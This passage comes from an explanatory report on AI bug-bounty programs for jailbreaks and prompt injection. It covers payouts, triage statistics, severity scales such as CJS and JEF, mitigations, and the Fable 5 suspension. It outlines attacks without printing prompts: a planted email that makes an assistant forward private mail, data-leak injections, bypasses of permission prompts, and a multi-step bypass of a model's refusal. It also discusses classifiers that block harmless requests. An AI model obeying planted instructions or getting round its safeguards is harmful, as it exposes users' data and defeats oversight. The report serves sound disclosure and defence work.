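OpenAI has since substantially raised its security bounty. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional findings can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). The $7,500 maximum that OpenAI set for safety reports in March is a quarter of the usual maximum for a critical vulnerability. OpenAI's teams can move reports between the two programs, so whether they classify a hijacked agent as a safety or security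 problem at triage could greatly affect the researcher's reward.

### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. They limit these programs to people they have accepted, who must sign confidentiality agreements.

OpenAI's first campaign, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered its ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions with one jailbreak prompt from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. That September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards but also required the prompt to work without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* in April 2026 cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize.

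In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced these separate campaigns with a continuing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. The program started with GPT-5.6 and is meant to cover later frontier models. OpenAI may choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

Anthropic's program has changed in a similar way. It first worked with invited researchers through the bounty platform HackerOne, then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system that Anthropic hadn't yet released. DIGIT reported a maximum of $25,000 for a later round in 2025. In May 2026, the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* set a maximum of $35,000 and allowed researchers to apply at any time.

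Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same safety classifiers as its most advanced public model. The researchers must find a technique that gets detailed answers to many of the questions. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. It has little interest in techniques that work on only one question, and it handles ordinary code flaws through a different program.

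These rules address much of what worried Google. It hardly matters whether a jailbreak harms the user when the company has chosen questions whose answers could harm many other people. A fixed set of questions also gives the triage team something definite to test. OpenAI's early campaigns avoided most arguments about duplicates by giving the full prize only to the first success. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so it still has to decide what counts as new.

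The number of possible jailbreaks is still a problem, but requiring jailbreaks to be universal reduces the problem, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on every question is much harder to find than one that works once. The requirement also makes the programs' scope very narrow. For example, neither program accepts reports of a reliable way to get instructions for a conventional bomb.

### Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5

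Anthropic opened a second channel after the dispute over the Fable 5 report that had prompted US export controls. In that report, Fable 5 had found software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the reported technique hadn't unlocked any capability unique to its strongest models.

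Around July 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that security researchers would be able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic has described the channel as a way to have jailbreaks reviewed and has not announced payment for them. Unlike the biological program, the channel came with no public requirement to apply first.

To know what counts, a researcher needs to know what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

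- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system for a security test. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but also block a large share as a safety margin.
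- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

A prompt that gets Fable 5 to write ransomware is clearly worth reporting, but getting it to do a task it had refused is a weaker finding if Anthropic considers the task low-risk. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

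Other companies also ask whether a model's answer gives an attacker anything new. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online. OpenAI's exclusion of easily searchable information follows the same reasoning. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for harmless rule-breaking, but it makes eligibility harder to predict, because researchers have to know what other models and tools can do, and that may change between when they find a jailbreak and when someone reviews it.

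### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and 0DIN

Microsoft's Copilot bounty doesn't normally pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker or produces content that only the attacker sees. This implies that an injection affecting someone else can qualify. Under the December 2024 terms, Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000, but only for flaws it rated important or critical, and nothing for inaccurate or offensive answers. It also asked for the conversation ID, which should help engineers find the exchange.

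Two other exclusions could matter a lot for behavioral flaws. Microsoft may refuse to reward a valid report if the company is already working on a broad mitigation for that kind of attack, or if it addresses the problem by changing the documentation rather than the product.

Meta is one of the nine vendors that actively invite AI reports. Piao, Woods and Li found that its policy emphasized model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The policy excluded AI flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced" and reduced payments because of factors such as limited internal access.

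The AI developer xAI, now SpaceXAI, separated model behavior from product security. In its February 2026 instructions, xAI asked researchers to email prompt injections and jailbreaks to its safety team and to send product flaws to a public HackerOne bounty that pays $250 to $20,000. It offered no reward for the emailed reports. This division is awkward for a report like the earlier email example, where a prompt injection leads to a data leak, because the researcher has to choose whether to report the injection to the safety team or the leak to HackerOne. In July 2026, xAI (2026) still directed people to its HackerOne bounty.

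xAI had earlier shown little interest in paying for such reports. In 2024, Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* described a researcher who reported prompt injections that could leak data from the Grok chatbot. The researcher spent weeks answering xAI's questions, but xAI closed every report as "Informational", a rating for which its current bounty pays nothing.

0DIN, a bounty program from Mozilla, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI products. Its *Program Scope* covers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others, and offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that produces restricted content. It excludes some topics for particular models, such as jailbreaks that get Claude models to discuss illicit substances. Mozilla doesn't develop these models, so it can pay for a jailbreak without suggesting that it will fix the flaw. This may be one reason 0DIN accepts reports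 that the developers exclude.

For applications and agents, 0DIN sets prices by what an injection lets the attacker do. It pays $1,000 to $5,000 for an injection that lets the attacker read private data, $2,500 to $7,500 for one that lets them change data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one that lets them run commands. The email report would count as unauthorized reading if the assistant were on 0DIN's list. The lowest price for such a leak is as high as the highest price for an ordinary jailbreak.

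### Current scopes compared

Companies change these terms often. Piao, Woods and Li counted 205 AI-related changes to vendors' policies between 2018 and August 2025, most of them to scope and eligibility. The table therefore gives a date for each set of terms. Microsoft's terms are the oldest and the most likely to have changed.

| Program | Accepts | Excludes | Payment | Open to | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
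| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | Up to $7,500 | Public | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that pass a biosafety challenge | Other kinds of report | $50,000, less for partial success | Accepted applicants | July 2026 |
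| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that give detailed help with biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, code flaws | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that unblock dangerous cybersecurity tasks | Revealing the system prompt, misuse unrelated to cybersecurity | None announced | Security researchers | July 2026 |
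| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program, from SecurityWeek and McDade | Rogue actions and other security or abuse flaws in AI products | Prompt injections as such, jailbreaks, alignment issues | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public | October 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Manipulation of the model or its answers, and disclosure of information, if important or critical | Injections that affect only the attacker, hallucinations, offensive answers | $4,000 to $30,000 | Public | December 2024 |
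| Meta, from Piao, Woods and Li | AI flaws, with attention to model theft and adversarial examples | Flaws that can't be reproduced consistently | Varies, with deductions | Public | August 2025 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Product flaws through the bounty, prompt injections and jailbreaks by email | Findings with negligible security impact | $250 to $20,000 for product flaws, none offered for email reports | Public | February 2026 |
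| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Jailbreaks of listed models, injections that read, change or run something in listed apps | Some topics and attack types for particular products | $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, $1,000 to $15,000 for apps | Public | April and June 2026 |

Several programs now accept reports of agent hijacking, at least if the attack is reliable and has a victim. Far fewer accept jailbreaks. If a jailbreak produces dangerous advice on a subject other than biology or cybersecurity, none of the developers' programs covered here clearly offers to pay for it, and 0DIN may offer $1,000 at most.

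Piao, Woods and Li compared the policies of the vendors in their sample with 320 reported incidents involving those vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they probably overstate the share of newsworthy harms and miss attacks that companies fixed quietly. Piao, Woods and Li recommend that vendors at least provide a dedicated channel for reports of harmful content, monitor the trends and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm, but they don't argue that bug bounties should pay for such reports.

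## How is a behavior report reproduced, deduplicated and scored?

Suppose a program that accepts behavior reports receives the hypothetical email report, in which a planted message got an assistant to forward private mail in four out of ten tries. An engineer now has to reproduce that result.

### Rebuilding the reporter's setup

Besides the model's name, the engineer needs to know its version and mode, how the researcher reached it, and where the researcher was. Most reporting forms have no separate fields for these details, and a mistake in any of them can make a report of a real flaw look false. If the researcher used the assistant's website and the engineer calls the same model through the API, the engineer's test will lack the website's system prompt, which the attack may have depended on. The developer may also have updated the system prompt or a classifier without renaming the model,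 so a careful researcher records the date and time of each attempt.

For an agent, the setup includes everything the model read before it acted, such as other messages in the mailbox and any saved memories, as well as the tools the user had connected. No form can reasonably collect all of this, and Longpre and colleagues expect that some recipients will have to write back with questions.

Developers can avoid some of this work by looking up the original session. In its HackerOne bounty for flaws in code and infrastructure, Anthropic requires researchers to use a HackerOne email address for their test accounts and to add their username to every request. Engineers should then be able to find those requests in the company's logs. An engineer can confirm from a log that the assistant forwarded the mail at a particular time, but still has to find out how often it would do so again.

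### The arithmetic of the 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an attack that hijacks someone else's agent only if it works at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement of the rule didn't specify how many tries to run or what counts as a try. An engineer might naturally choose ten, but with ten tries many verdicts would depend on chance.

An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% satisfies the rule, but it has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries, because 386 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of successes and failures contain four successes or fewer. An attack with a true rate of 40% doesn't satisfy the rule, but it has about a 37% chance of reaching five successes. The email researcher's four successes in ten tries are therefore weak evidence either way.

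| True success rate | Chance of 5 or more successes in 10 tries | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least 1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | over 99% | 4 |
| 50% | 62% | over 99% | 5 |
| 40% | 37% | over 99% | 6 |
| 8% | 0.06% | 57% | 36 |
| 1% | close to 0% | 10% | 299 |

Running more tries makes the result more reliable, unless the attack's true success rate is right at the 50% threshold. With 100 tries, an attack that works 60% of the time falls below the threshold only about 2% of the time, compared with 17% for ten tries. An attack that works 40% of the time reaches the threshold in about 3% of 100-try tests. One that works exactly half the time falls below it in 46% of them, and no amount of testing will settle that case.

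The rule excludes some attacks that would do a lot of damage. An attack that works 8% of the time has almost no chance of qualifying, but it succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). If an attacker sends it to a thousand people who each ask their assistant for one summary, about 80 of them will lose their mail, and the extra emails cost almost nothing to send. The threshold is easier to defend as a way to save engineers' time, since they can usually confirm a 50% attack in five tries but may need dozens for an 8% attack.

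The 57% figure depends on the tries being independent, and ten tries on one mailbox may not be, because the other messages stay the same. At the extreme, an attack might always work in 8% of mailboxes and never in the rest. A researcher who tested a single mailbox would then see ten successes or none. Testing several mailboxes and reporting the results for each is therefore worthwhile.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by reporting their best result. Suppose someone tests twenty wordings ten times each, and every wording really works 30% of the time. There is about a 96% chance that at least one reaches five successes. The researcher reports that wording in good faith as meeting the threshold, and the engineer who retests it sees about three successes in ten. To avoid this, the researcher can retest the chosen wording and report only the new results.

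A program can also leave out a minimum success rate. For its private bounty on biological jailbreaks, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that "reliably" gets answers that violate its policy. This lets the triage team accept a low success rate if the answers are dangerous enough, but researchers have less idea of when they have tested enough.

### When two reports describe one flaw

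When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic's HackerOne bounty pays for the first report it received that engineers can fully reproduce. That program doesn't cover jailbreaks. Google also pays only the first reporter. This rule is awkward for attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose Ana reports a prompt injection on Monday that works 20% of the time. An engineer tries it three times, sees it fail each time (a 51% chance), and closes the report. On Thursday, Ben reports the same injection with better wording that works 70% of the time, and he gets the money. This is fair if the program pays for a convincing demonstration, but not if it pays for noticing the problem.

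The triage team also has to decide whether Ana and Ben found the same flaw. Comparing the wording of their prompts doesn't help much, because a trivial rewrite would make any report look new. Comparing the type of attack can make different flaws look the same, since "prompt injection" covers flaws that need quite different repairs. In both the Superhuman leak and the Claude leak described earlier, planted text caused private data to reach an attacker. But the Superhuman attack used a rule about loading images, and the Claude attack used links on pages that Claude had fetched. If both flaws had been in the same product, fixing one would have left the other open. Researchers have good reason to complain when a vendor merges such reports because they share a label.

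A more useful test for duplicates is whether a single fix would stop both attacks. Anthropic pays one bounty for multiple vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers had found ways around the request. In May 2026, while working on a broader fix, Anthropic warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

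This saves engineers from patching one bypass after another in code they are about to replace. But outsiders can't check whether a report duplicates an unreleased fix. They have to wait for the release and try the bypass again. If it still works, the report wasn't a duplicate.

When the fix is a change to a model or a classifier, whether two reports describe the same flaw may be a matter of degree. A developer might train a classifier on Ana's prompt and find that the success rate of Ben's prompt falls from 70% to 25%, so the two reports overlap only in part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. (Both have worked on finding jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.) Where such a method works, everything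 it blocks could reasonably count as one flaw. But the developer learns what the method blocks only after building the fix, and researchers want to know about payment before then.

### What CVSS captures and misses

CVSS can give the email report a sensible score. In version 3.1, the scorer records how the attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do anything. The scorer also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The planted message arrives over the internet, its sender needs no account with the assistant, and the victim has to ask for a summary. If the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality as high, finds no other damage and treats the mailbox as part of the assistant's own system, the formula gives 6.5, a medium score.

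The success rate fits naturally only under attack complexity, which can be low or high. A scorer who chooses high, because the attacker can't control whether the model obeys, gets 5.3 instead. With only two settings, attacks that work 60% and 6% of the time can easily get the same score.

CVSS hardly works for jailbreaks. It scores damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a model writes ransomware for the person who asked for it, no data leaks or changes and the service stays up, so the formula gives 0. A scorer could count the failed safeguard as a loss of integrity, but the score still wouldn't distinguish working ransomware from a vague description of how ransomware operates.

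CVSS base scores also don't account for the circumstances in which a product is used. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act on its own in a company's live systems. Security teams have the same problem with ordinary software, because a base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has stopped basing US federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision framework that takes such circumstances into account.

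Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a CVE within 30 days. The system is little help with a flaw that has no CVE identifier.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers jailbreaks, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), manipulated models and misaligned agents. Its first task is to score OWASP's list of core security risks for agents, and this focus suits reports like the email one. Like CVSS, AIVSS produces a number and considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw. It has also adopted SSVC's decision trees. AIVSS was at version 0.8 when the newsletter Resilient Cyber described it favorably, but the newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and so not a neutral source.

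### 0DIN's score for jailbreaks

Mozilla's bounty program 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, mainly by how widely they work and how good the answers are. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. S is the share of subjects on which it works, or zero if nobody can adapt it to another subject. F is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers that average 80% for quality.

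0DIN measures the quality of a jailbreak with five standard tests. Four cover illegal drugs and chemical or biological weapons, and the fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter* the model reproduces word for word. The first four give credit for particular technical details, but not for ingredients that a model mentions while warning against them. To submit a jailbreak for a bounty, a researcher needs a score of at least 70% on one of those four tests or 80% on the *Harry Potter* test. 0DIN considers some models, including xAI's Grok, too willing to break content policies, so the jailbreak must also work on at least one model outside that group.

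Because so much of this is mechanical, two people who test the same jailbreak should get similar scores. But the formula strongly favors jailbreaks that work on many models. If the tests cover five vendors and 31 models, the most that 0DIN counts, a technique that gets a perfect answer from just one model, and only about nerve agents, scores about 3.5. A technique that works on every model and subject scores 8.5, even if its answers are only 50% quality. This weighting suits a program that covers many companies' models, but it could badly underrate a jailbreak of the only model with a new capability.

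### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's proposed scale gives much more weight to what an attacker gains. Anthropic published the draft around July 1, 2026, after a disputed jailbreak report led to US export controls on Fable 5. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its program for using powerful models to secure software. Anthropic argues that a shared standard would help developers triage new findings and give governments consistent descriptions of the risk.

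The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes and adds the ratings to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What the scorer considers | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
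| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Nothing new, which scores 0 and ends the scoring | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 | Many different tasks or targets |
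| Ease of weaponization | How much work and prompting skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public or very easy to find |

A finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

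The capability gain and ease of weaponization axes involve different kinds of skill. The first concerns expertise in security, so a jailbreak scores higher if it helps professionals and not only beginners. The second concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate might still produce something that would impress an experienced hacker.

The scale has no equivalent of OpenAI's 50% rule, so an unreliable jailbreak can get a lower score without being ineligible. A jailbreak loses points for ease of weaponization if it needs many retries. It also loses points for capability gain if only a few of its many answers are correct, because the attacker needs expertise to pick those out. Lowering the score seems better than excluding an attack that rarely works but does serious damage when it does.

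A scorer may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for raising it. A jailbreak might produce one extremely dangerous result, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It might exploit a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it might become much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

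Discretion is necessary because adding the scores can give odd results. A jailbreak that yields one devastating vulnerability after weeks of skilled prompting, and that only a trusted reporter knows about, could get the maximum of 4 for capability gain and almost nothing on the other axes. A widely known jailbreak with a modest capability gain could get a higher total.

Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's severity if no fix is likely soon, while OpenAI reserves its top safety reward for reports that include clear steps or mitigations. A problem that is hard to fix may therefore be rated more severe at Anthropic but miss the top reward at OpenAI. These policies are compatible because danger and payment are separate questions, but the most serious finding may not earn the most money.

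Discoverability is unusual because it can change without any change to the model. A jailbreak that scores 0 on this axis while its finder keeps it confidential would get the full score if somebody posted it online, and the triage team would have to score it again. The team also needs to know at the start whether the reporter has published the technique or plans to. Only two of the forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed include that question.

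### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The same model behavior can also get different scores at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool that was part of a huge number of Java programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Log4Shell became public in December 2021.

If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have been severe. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems whose owners didn't know they were vulnerable.

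If someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find the same vulnerability, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects it. Capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but other available tools have improved.

There is a good case for scoring jailbreaks this way. A severity score should help a developer decide what to fix first, and blocking an answer does little good if an attacker can get it from a free scanner. Defenders also use these models to find vulnerabilities, so treating every such answer as an emergency would take a useful tool away from them.

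But a jailbreak can get a low score even though the safeguard failed. If it gets past Fable 5's classifiers but produces only what other models can do, it is CJS-0. The same technique might get past the classifiers on a more capable successor and produce something dangerous. A developer who closed the report as informational would have ignored an early warning, so it would be safer to keep CJS-0 techniques and retest them on each new model.

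The baseline also depends on what other developers allow. When one company releases a model that readily helps attackers, a jailbreak that gets the same help from another model no longer provides a capability gain. This measures added risk accurately, since the attacker has another source. But every company can then cite the others' models to justify a low score, and scores fall as safeguards across the industry get worse.

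To score a report, a triage team has to run the same task on other models and tools as well as read the transcript. It also has to record the date, because a report from March might need a new score by September if a capable open-weight model has come out in between.

### Who assigns the score

The developer of the jailbroken model usually decides how severe the jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies often use unpublished rubrics, and that the rubrics differ so much that one company's top-severity finding might barely interest another. They also argue that developers, who like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, have a reason to understate severity. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity.

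Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a higher rating brings them more credit and sometimes more money. That is a reason to have someone other than the developer or the reporter assign the rating.

A published scale like CJS, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave support, answers part of the objection because outsiders can see what counts and argue about a particular axis. The ban on lowering a provisional level also prevents a company from overruling an embarrassing result after scoring. But the company still chooses the scores that go into the total, and a zero for capability gain alone ends the process. Judging capability gain takes the most expertise and leaves the most room for disagreement, so an independent check would be most valuable there.

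Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a separate organization to receive and grade reports for all developers.

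Resilient Cyber would prefer that the scale move to an industry body such as OWASP, because a scale owned by the companies it grades will struggle to win trust. It also warns that practitioners may otherwise have to translate between the separate scales of each company and regulator. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead favors having the US government collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity. Officials have no product to protect, but they may overstate severity. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government restricted Fable 5 over a technique that added little to what attackers could already do.

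The draft CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't apply to the email report, in which the attacker wants somebody's mail rather than the model's expertise.

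## What do developers change after accepting a report?

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email assistant accepts the report that a planted message can make it forward private mail. Training the model to ignore such messages might take months, and attackers could keep sending them in the meantime. The developer can change the parts around the model more quickly, and can combine several of these changes.

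| Change | Time to ship | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Hours | Known users of a jailbreak | Keeping and searching customers' data |
| Editing the system prompt | Hours | Some bad behavior in the developer's own apps | Changes to unrelated answers |
| Narrowing permissions or closing an outgoing channel | Days | One route from bad behavior to harm | A lost or slower feature |
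| Retraining a safety classifier | Weeks | A reported technique or a dangerous subject | More blocked harmless requests |
| Training the model further | Months | Bad behavior in every product that uses the new version | Side effects and a new round of testing |
| Delaying a release | Weeks or months | Harm from the new model | Lost sales and a smaller lead |
| Withdrawing a model | Hours | All harm from the model | All legitimate use of it |

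The times for classifiers and withdrawal come from Anthropic's experience in 2026, and the others are rough estimates based on the work involved. Withdrawal is quick, but its drawbacks are serious enough that it belongs at the end of the list.

### Account suspensions

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can search its logs for a reported jailbreak and suspend the accounts that used it. This doesn't require changing the product, so it can happen on the day the report arrives. Anthropic planned on this kind of response when it launched Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, the company had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, expected some to succeed, and relied on monitoring to detect and shut them down.

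Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for monitoring, a policy it says has real downsides with customers. One purpose is to catch abuse spread over several requests, each of which might look harmless on its own. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says it won't train new models on the data, logs all human access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

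Suspending an account leaves the flaw in place, and the attacker may come back with another account. It also works much better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. In the email report, for example, the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

Suspensions work best when the developer knows who its customers are. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos at the US government's request. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, so it could remove one without affecting the rest.

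### Edits to the system prompt

The developer of the email assistant could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions inside emails. This needs no training and can go live within hours. Anthropic used the same method on claude.ai for some of the problems it listed in the Mythos 5 system card.

However, the new sentence is only more text, and the model may still follow the attacker's text instead. The sentence might cut leaks from four tries in ten to one, and a reworded message might bring the rate back up. It is also present in every conversation, including those without a planted message, so the assistant may ignore a colleague's request that the user wanted it to handle.

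### Permissions and outgoing channels

A programmer could instead change the harness so that the assistant sends mail only to people the user has written to before and asks the user before sending mail to anyone else. The rule applies no matter how the attacker words the message. Anthropic made this kind of change when it stopped Claude's web_fetch tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

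Such a rule may take an hour to write, but the team also has to look for other ways an attacker could get the private text out. If the assistant can create calendar invitations, for example, an attacker might have it send the text in an invitation instead.

Narrower permissions make the product somewhat less convenient, or require users to approve more actions. Too many approval requests weaken the protection, because someone who has approved twenty ordinary emails may approve the next one without reading it. Narrower permissions also do little against a jailbreak that only gets the model to write dangerous text.

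### Retraining a safety classifier

For jailbreaks of that kind, developers can retrain the safety classifier to change what it blocks without changing how the main model answers other requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised a classifier and its "constitution", the written rules about what to block and what to allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then produced new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still caught dangerous requests while letting more harmless ones through.

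The rules are hard to write because the same work can be medicine or weapons research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A simple rule against helping people isolate toxins would have blocked that work.

The August update loosened the classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Users can now get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

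To fix a reported jailbreak, a team can tighten the classifier by adding examples of the technique to its training data, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Without the harmless examples, the classifier might learn to block anything that looks similar. The work also takes people away from other projects. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

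### The safety margin

The team also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At a relaxed setting, it blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. At a strict setting, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The strict setting blocks nine more harmful requests but also blocks 19,000 more harmless ones. Most blocks are mistakes at either setting because harmful requests are so rare.

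Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. A jailbreak may make a request look safer to the classifier than it is. With a wide margin, a weak jailbreak might be enough for a borderline task, such as finding simple bugs, but not for writing ransomware. On June 30, Anthropic said that all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor and enabled only borderline tasks.

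A model that refuses more harmless tasks seems likely to create extra work at triage, because researchers have more chances to get around a refusal and report a bypass. The developer then has to explain why it blocked something it doesn't consider dangerous.

A wide margin also makes a model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. CNAS argues that developers often have to overcorrect in this way to stay safe against the latest attacks. It notes that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

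### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week. According to CyberScoop, they asked the model to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers got past the refusal with a manual, multi-step process. The model then found the vulnerabilities and wrote one exploit.

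Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. An earlier Fortune article (2026) said it was unclear when Amazon had first made contact. On Thursday, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

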